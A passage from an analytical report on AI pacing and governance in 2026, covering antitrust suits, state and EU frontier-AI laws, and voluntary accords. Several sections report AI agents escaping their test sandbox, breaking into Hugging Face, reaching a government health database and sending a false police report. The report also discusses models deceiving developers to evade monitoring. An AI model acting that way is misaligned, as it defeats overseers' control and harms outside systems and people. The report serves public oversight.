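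According to Felstead, a pause is more likely to hold if the companies commit themselves, notify and check one another, and punish a breach, but these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A careful lawyer would therefore remove the penalty that makes mutual restraint stable in the table.

By this reasoning, OpenAI's and Amodei's proposals of 30 November carry different risks. Amodei asks for a federal law, and a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. OpenAI wants the laboratories to observe common limits on capabilities. If they agreed on such limits among themselves, without a law, their agreement would be close to the form that Felstead considers most dangerous.

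### The request for a waiver

Amodei raised the legal problem in his September essay. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes him as writing that it would help if the US government mediated talks between laboratories "or at least" enabled them. He asked officials only to grant a "narrow waiver" for some safety discussions, not to join the talks.

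Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin work on safety. The two positions are compatible. Companies can admit evaluators, publish test results, strengthen their security and do a good deal of joint research without agreeing on pace. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal avenues leave more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Altman's answer is least adequate on limits to the rate of progress.

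The request met with suspicion in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new regulation. He was concerned that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond a waiver for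 certain conversations.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but even a sincere request would deserve suspicion. A leading company that fears a catastrophe also benefits from an agreement that fixes everyone's position while it is ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage is what attracts companies to the idea, and it is also what would worry an antitrust official.

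### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests on a single claim under Section 1 that the four companies agreed to improve their models more slowly (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement, and they hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

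The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis as acceptance. They also allege that company representatives had been meeting regularly since July. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

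They object that the companies took a "shortcut" by agreeing on collective restraint. They accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down, and they do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. They also do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

The public endorsements look like weak evidence of an agreement, because they were too vague to make clear what an executive would have to do to break it. Lehane's statement may be more useful to the plaintiffs, because it shows that the companies were working together. Much would then depend on whether they discussed safety methods or the timing of models.

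The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. They argue that subscribers pay for a stream of improvements, and overpay if the improvements slow while the price stays the same. According to Levine, they concede that the effect has not yet appeared in any product, because development takes months. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models. The delays both companies have announced would not help the plaintiffs much either, unless they could show that one company delayed because of an agreement with another.

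By early October the companies had not responded, and the court had not certified a class. The responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins is scheduled to hold the first case conference on 23 December. Even a weak suit can discourage cooperation, because the companies' lawyers now know that plaintiffs may quote a friendly social media reply in court.

### Guidance or an exemption?

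The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust*, published on 17 November 2026, quotes them anonymously and gives no count.

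Several experts thought existing law was enough. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could address safety within existing law, while another wanted regulation in advance because developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives. The more common view was that the Justice Department and the FTC should say what they would allow. A company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. One expert stressed that the replies would have to be prompt, and warned that industries had long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

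Another expert objected to letting agencies weigh lost competition against greater safety, because the 1978 engineers' case might forbid it and because officials who accepted safety as an excuse might have to accept other social goals too. This expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can withdraw bad guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a bad law. Only one of the quoted answers allowed for the possibility of an exemption.

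Felstead also wants guidance, and by June the two agencies had already opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines on collaboration among competitors. He wants the guidelines to specify when a court should weigh the effects of a pause instead of condemning it automatically. Guidance indicates how the federal agencies are likely to act, but it does not stop a state attorney general or a group of subscribers from suing, so a business review letter would not have prevented *Buist*. A law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would protect them much better. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution, but also the least likely in the near term.

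## How did critics and the public respond?

Others besides officials in Washington doubted the companies' motives. Between July and November 2026, scholars, rival developers, campaigners and a US senator also attacked what the companies were doing or proposing, sometimes for opposite reasons. The argument reached a much wider audience in September. On the 9th, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged over the next few days, as the chief executives made their own calls for a slowdown.

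### Would the rules protect the companies that propose them?

Five days after Amodei's September essay, Karpf argued that every proposal in it would benefit Anthropic. He said the company wanted the government to impose on the whole industry the testing and auditing it had already adopted, rules it could meet more easily than its competitors. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf thought Amodei's fears were genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

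In July the French open-weight developer Mistral objected to a report on AI companies' safety practices, arguing that the report's approach penalised open-source work. Mistral told Axios that businesses that download its models can add whatever safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It also saw a risk in letting "a handful of companies" decide behind closed doors what was safe for everyone else.

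Anthropic can answer that its June proposal would exempt small firms. Amodei also argued in October that Anthropic had backed California's frontier AI law when doing so was "politically perilous to the company", and that it had wanted a stronger version than the one that passed.

The exemption is a good answer for start-ups but a poor one for large open-weight developers. Anthropic can meet a rule against misuse by running classifiers on its own servers. A developer that publishes its weights cannot, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the classifiers. A rule that required the same protection from both would in practice ban the most capable open-weight models. A ban might be justified if those models were dangerous enough, but the rule's supporters would have to make the case for one.

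A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, and that later leaked, supports the charge better than speculation about motives does. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. By 30 November he wanted to leave states much more freedom, so the criticism may have had some effect.

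### Who should set the pace?

Karpf's main objection is that the industry should not regulate itself, even if all of Amodei's proposals are good. He agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and he believes that Amodei means what he writes. But he argues that commercial pressure predictably distorts good intentions and that Anthropic can revise its proposals whenever they become inconvenient. He would prefer that public authorities use the powers they have. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argued that the commission could do much more to enforce existing rules and hold companies liable for harm.

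Karpf uses embedded evaluators as his example. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines, and that evaluators at Anthropic would have neither advantage. He had seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned a fifth as much as Anthropic's employees, he argues, they would eventually apply for jobs there. If they earned the same, the money would come from people deeply invested in Anthropic. Either way, he expects a relationship like the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that had approved its accounts.

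Karpf is right about the weakness of a voluntary arrangement, but he exaggerates when he writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asked in June for a government veto over releases, and in November he wanted the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Such a law would give evaluators legal backing, but it wouldn't settle who pays them or where they work next. METR, one of Anthropic's evaluators, published a critical review of part of an Anthropic risk report in October, which is some evidence that access has not kept it from criticizing the company.

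### "Not a safe AI company"

In September Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, despite its own warnings that people could lose control of such systems and that a few people could gain too much power from them. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation.

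*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an announcement in which the center accused Anthropic of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropping its promise to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

The signatories seldom agree about AI. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to halt the race towards superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf, who also signed, co-founded Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into. Other signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according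 to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Such a broad coalition can agree on what it rejects but not on what should replace it. The statement doesn't propose a speed of development, and Soares and Verdon could not both support any particular one. Some signatories also run AI companies. None of this refutes the charge, but it limits what the signatures can show. They are evidence that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond people who fear extinction, but not that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals. The organisers describe the rivals as racing too, but object that Anthropic alone presents itself as the safety company.

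The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic announced its February policy and published its reasons, but it narrowed its security standard in May 2025, eight days before it had to meet that standard.

#### Anthropic's answer

Amodei had answered much the same charges in October, when Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. Mowshowitz reproduces the list and summarises the reply:

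| Calvin's complaint | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic designs its own chips, has deals for $500 billion of computing power, spends heavily on speeding up AI research, and lets Claude lead 26 per cent of its AI development | This is ordinary business and began before his call for pacing |
| It dropped its promise to pause, and wrote a weaker "compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use | The company needed the flexibility |
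| It told Congress that Claude's break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, commented that "you can't do safety from second place", and shared the draft bill | It could have handled these better |

Amodei then listed costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety in the same year, including delaying Claude Mythos, filtering biological questions strictly, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting state regulation. He argued that these far outweighed Calvin's list. He also defended the strategy behind them, the "race to the top", and said it worked much better if the company practising it was at the frontier.

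Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a great deal through these decisions, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The decisions are good evidence that the company cares about safety, but they don't rebut the charge of racing, because Amodei's strategy requires Anthropic to stay near the front. Amodei's answer about chips and computing power is also incomplete. The spending began before September, which explains why he had not yet changed it but not why it should continue afterwards.

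The central disagreement is over whether a careful leader makes its rivals more careful. So far, rivals have mainly copied the measures that were easy to adopt. Investors were not deterred. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, a record for a first share sale, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, disputes what counts as safety. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that Anthropic's policy has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. People had already used Claude in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data. Anthropic's original policy deliberately left most such harms to other work, so it was consistent on this point. But a customer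 who heard "safety company" might reasonably have expected the term to cover fraud.

### From a senator's letter to a lawsuit

Other critics thought the companies should already have stopped. On 10 August Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, and quoted their companies' promises to pause or halt development. He argued that AI had reached a critical threshold, citing the summer's break-ins and news that week that AI had helped create new viruses. He told them to "Stand by your words" and said that he and his Senate colleagues would act if they did not.

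By the time of the letter, the three promises were not equally binding. Anthropic had withdrawn its promise in February. Meta's applied only if Meta itself found that a model had reached its critical level and that it could not reduce the risk. The letter was closest to right about OpenAI, which had announced three days earlier that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks and had paused some work on it. But OpenAI's framework required a halt only until the company had specified adequate safeguards. None of the quoted promises provided for the general pause Sanders wanted.

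Three months later, on 12 November, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to order what Sanders had requested. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

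The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to stop unlawful business practices. The plaintiffs allege five such practices, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. They also say the threat has forced them to divert resources from other work, which matters because private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property.

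The plaintiffs draw much of their evidence from the defendants' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Musk's warning of "civilization destruction". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Executives who have made such statements will find it hard to argue in court that the danger isn't real.

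The incidents that have already happened may matter more than the risk of future catastrophe, because a future risk is not a present violation of the law. The plaintiffs cite an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. But the incidents they describe first involve models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while the freeze would also bind Google, Meta and SpaceX. A judge might well consider a narrower order, such as one on how companies isolate agents during testing.

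Subscribers had already sued the companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down before the plaintiffs in this suit accused them of failing to stop. By 13 November no defendant had filed a response, and the companies had not immediately answered the Associated Press's requests for comment. If the plaintiffs won, a court order would bind all five companies without the antitrust risk of a private agreement, though it would not bind developers in China. The suit could also make executives less willing to speak openly about the dangers they see.

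### The case for open access

Zuckerberg had drawn the opposite conclusion from the summer's events, arguing in a 28 July essay that making "personal superintelligence" available to as many people as possible would guard against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. On 24 July Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had argued that open models give American developers and cyber defenders more tools. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that Huang persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open weights.

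Both men also have commercial interests here, since Nvidia sells more chips if more companies build and run models. But their worry about concentrated power is serious, and several signers of the statement against Anthropic share it. Slowing the leaders' progress would not by itself reduce that concentration, and might increase it if only a few approved companies could train or use the strongest models.

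Amodei replied on 27 July to the wider argument for open models, without endorsing a blanket ban on them. He called for mandatory safety tests and for tighter controls on chips and on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). He was concerned that dangerous abilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them.

Which side is right depends partly on the danger. Open models can help defenders find and repair software flaws, so wide access may improve cybersecurity if repairs keep up with attacks. There is no comparable quick repair for a new pathogen. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the weights of models that pass tests for the worst dangers and restrict the rest. OpenAI seemed to want something similar, since it signed Huang's letter and Altman told reporters that its researchers had helped shape the staff statement on pacing. The compromise becomes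 harder to maintain as open-weight models approach the frontier, as the Chinese model Kimi K3 did that summer.

### Public opinion

In a September 2026 poll of US adults by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent said "about right" and 8 per cent said "too slow". Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that the concern crosses party lines. Coxon's resignation and the chief executives' calls also came in September, so the news may have raised the "too fast" figure somewhat.

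The center also asked how important various goals should be for the government. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting American workers. About half rated promoting innovation as extremely or very important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. The public therefore seems less concerned about losing to China, one of the main arguments against a slowdown, than about keeping AI under human control. But people could call every goal important, so the answers don't show which one they would give up.

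People also answer "too fast" for different reasons. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Amodei's proposals would do little for him, because they are meant to gain time for safety work rather than protect jobs.

Few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI, according to a poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders, and 67 per cent disapprove of the performance of President Trump, who has resisted a slowdown. The poll suggests that slower development would be popular in principle, but it doesn't show how long a delay voters would accept if it also delayed new medicines.

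## What have governments required or agreed?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws that build on the companies' safety frameworks. These laws require developers to explain how they manage severe risks and to report some accidents, but none of them limits how fast a company may improve its models. The White House has obtained a signed promise from six companies, but they face no penalty for breaking it. The latest agreements between countries are no more binding.

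### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The requirement to comply makes these formerly voluntary frameworks enforceable. A company that ignored its own framework used to risk only its reputation, but the state's attorney general can now seek up to $1 million for each violation.

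Under SB 53, the company still decides what to promise. Its framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, protection of unreleased weights and risks from internal use. The law doesn't specify where a threshold should be or which safeguards a model needs when it reaches one, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. The law also cannot impose a pause that a company hasn't promised. But if a framework adopted under the law includes a promise to halt, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does at the Critical level, breaking that promise could be illegal.

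A company can also change its promise, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic's own rule is stricter, because it must publish the new text by the day the change takes effect.

Some companies now keep a separate document for regulators. OpenAI has its companion document of May 2026, and Anthropic has a "compliance framework" that Nathan Calvin criticised as weaker than its main policy. A company with two documents may be able to break the more ambitious one without being fined, so the law may enforce only the more modest promises. However, a company that faced fines over every sentence of its main policy would probably cut the policy down.

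The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without keeping its own safety commitments. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyberattacks, and the two sides disagreed about whether that rating required protection against a misaligned model under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance".

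#### What a developer must report

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

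A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If lives are in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public doesn't see these reports, but from January 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary each year.

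The Hugging Face break-in did not clearly fit any of the four kinds of incident. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it, because the law covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the fourth kind of incident requires no injury. The exclusion also covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test measured hacking.

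One could therefore argue that OpenAI did have to report the break-in, if its agents used deception to escape. OpenAI could reply that exploiting a software flaw is not deception. Lawmakers could settle the question by requiring developers to report every time a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's systems, even if no one is hurt.

#### Which models the law covers

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By Kaplan's figures, most Claude models released in 2026 seem to fall outside the law. Anthropic may still apply its framework to these models, but on a plain reading of the law, California could not require it to publish their test results or report incidents involving them.

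The legislature expected the definition to become outdated, so California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update it.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and the legislature later amended it to resemble California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing one template. New York's law differs from California's mainly in its shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and its fines, which rise to $3 million after a first violation.

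Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the signed act, sets rules for audits of developers. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, which includes following its own framework,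 so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

From January 2027, the bill also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. They do not have to prove that the model is safe, so the requirement looks only a little like a licence.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models because it presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that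 doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show that it complies in some other way.

Companies that sign the safety chapter must write a framework, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office. They also agree not to continue developing, selling or using a model unless they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest any of the four regimes comes to requiring a halt, and unlike SB 53, it applies whether or not the company promised one in its framework. Each company chooses its criteria for acceptable risk, although the AI Office can challenge them. A company may develop models that meet those criteria as fast as it likes.

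| Law | Must a company publish a framework and follow it? | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, both | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, both | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
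| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, both, with a yearly audit | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Signatories must follow one, but need publish only a summary, and only where necessary to manage risk | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines available since August 2026 |

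Latham & Watkins (2026) add that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, 500 times the highest fine for a single violation in Illinois. The state laws probably do more by creating public evidence and making it illegal to mislead people about safety than by threatening profits.

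### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. He relied on laws much older than SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two in its caption, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute.

According to the complaint's first claim, OpenAI told the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but deliberately removed their protections and failed to follow its own internal policies. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If a court accepts this claim, a company could be liable for not keeping its own safety assurances, even where no AI law requires it to keep them.

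The nuisance claim is that unsafe testing endangers the public, somewhat as a factory does when it pollutes a river. Bonta argues that people who use internet-connected computers should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

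An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The spokesperson added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry.

This could help OpenAI if it shows that no known precaution would have prevented the attack. It could also hurt OpenAI, because Bonta's case depends on the attack having been foreseeable, and a danger that every laboratory knows about is easier to foresee. OpenAI has also tightened the isolation and monitoring of its research systems since July, so Bonta can ask why it did not do so earlier.

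The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on what a court counted as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $200,000. If it counted a misleading assurance to each of ten million Californians, the maximum would be $25 billion, although a judge could set a far smaller sum.

An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more. It could stop some experiments until safeguards are in place, much as OpenAI did voluntarily in the autumn, but the company could continue its other work. Bonta's suit also has one advantage over the suit four nonprofits filed under the same law four days earlier, because an attorney general does not have to show a loss of money or property.

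Barmann notes that Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. In August, 15 states jointly demanded that OpenAI explain the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a framework under which companies could let the government review frontier models, but the administration kept the framework confidential. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked President Trump on 9 September to publish it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported a broader federal bill, but it was still before Congress in mid-November.

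Trump objected to slowing down mainly because he did not want to hold back a technology he expects to matter more than the Industrial Revolution. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. On the morning of 29 September, Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology. Later that day, after lunch with technology executives, he published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He had just ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

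Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, were not among the signatories. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the one-page text, which asks each company for four layers of controls and audits:

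1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
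4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The accord is more useful than its length suggests because it addresses internal audit, which Stelling and colleagues found missing at most companies, and monitoring during training, which was incomplete at OpenAI in July. But Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of these practices.

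The four layers set no level of capability or risk at which a company must stop. They also don't limit the pace of development, although calls for a slowdown helped lead to the meeting. If the outside auditor found that the controls had failed, the board committee would have to make sure the company fixed them, but the company would not have to pause in the meantime.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no agency checks whether the companies comply, and no court can fine them for breaking the accord itself. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump told reporters the companies should police themselves. A company that falls short risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure. It might also face a claim like Bonta's if it told customers that it had the four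 layers when it didn't.

The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Two months later, Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block training.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Those meetings could help careful companies share what they learn, but agreeing there to slow development would still carry antitrust risk, even with a president's signature.

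### Agreements between countries

The United States and China agreed in September on a hotline for AI incidents. They might need it for incidents like the summer's break-ins. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage", and that an indictment or sanctions could follow. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network by accident, China might mistake this for an attack by the US government.

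A hotline lets one government warn the other or ask what happened before it retaliates. This works only if the government knows about the incident, and OpenAI didn't learn of the July attack until Hugging Face told it. The other government also has to believe the explanation. A hotline doesn't make either country slow down, but it is useful even if both keep racing, so they could agree to it without trusting each other's promises.

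The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

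By describing how one company's agents escaped, the alerts may help another company fix the same weakness. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, and the rivalry between the two countries is the main argument against slowing down. The Paris Call also commits Anthropic and OpenAI to less than the European code they have already signed.

On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can propose such a framework, but only governments can bind themselves to it. The American government had already objected to the general idea in February, when the head of its delegation called for "the rejection of global governance" in favour of each country's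 sovereignty over AI (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The hotline suggests that the administration will accept a narrow arrangement with a rival, but independent oversight of American companies would be a much larger commitment.

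## How can outsiders check what happens inside a company?

The White House Accord asks six companies to let an independent auditor or evaluator check their controls, but no agency makes sure that this person sees enough to judge. An outsider who wants to know whether a company keeps its promises has at least four things to check, and each needs different evidence:

| What an outsider wants to know | Evidence needed | How the answer could still mislead |
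|---|---|---|
| Did the company run its tests as it described? | Test settings, complete transcripts, and a chance to repeat the tests | The company tests a weaker version of the model, or reports only its best run |
| Do the safeguards work? | A chance to attack them, and monitoring records from everyday use | Evaluators attack a stronger version than the one in daily use |
| Is a stronger model in undisclosed use? | A list of all training runs, compared with records of computing power and with what staff say | The company leaves a model off the list |
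| Is a promised delay real? | Dated records of training jobs, and of who used which model for what | Staff continue the same work under another name |

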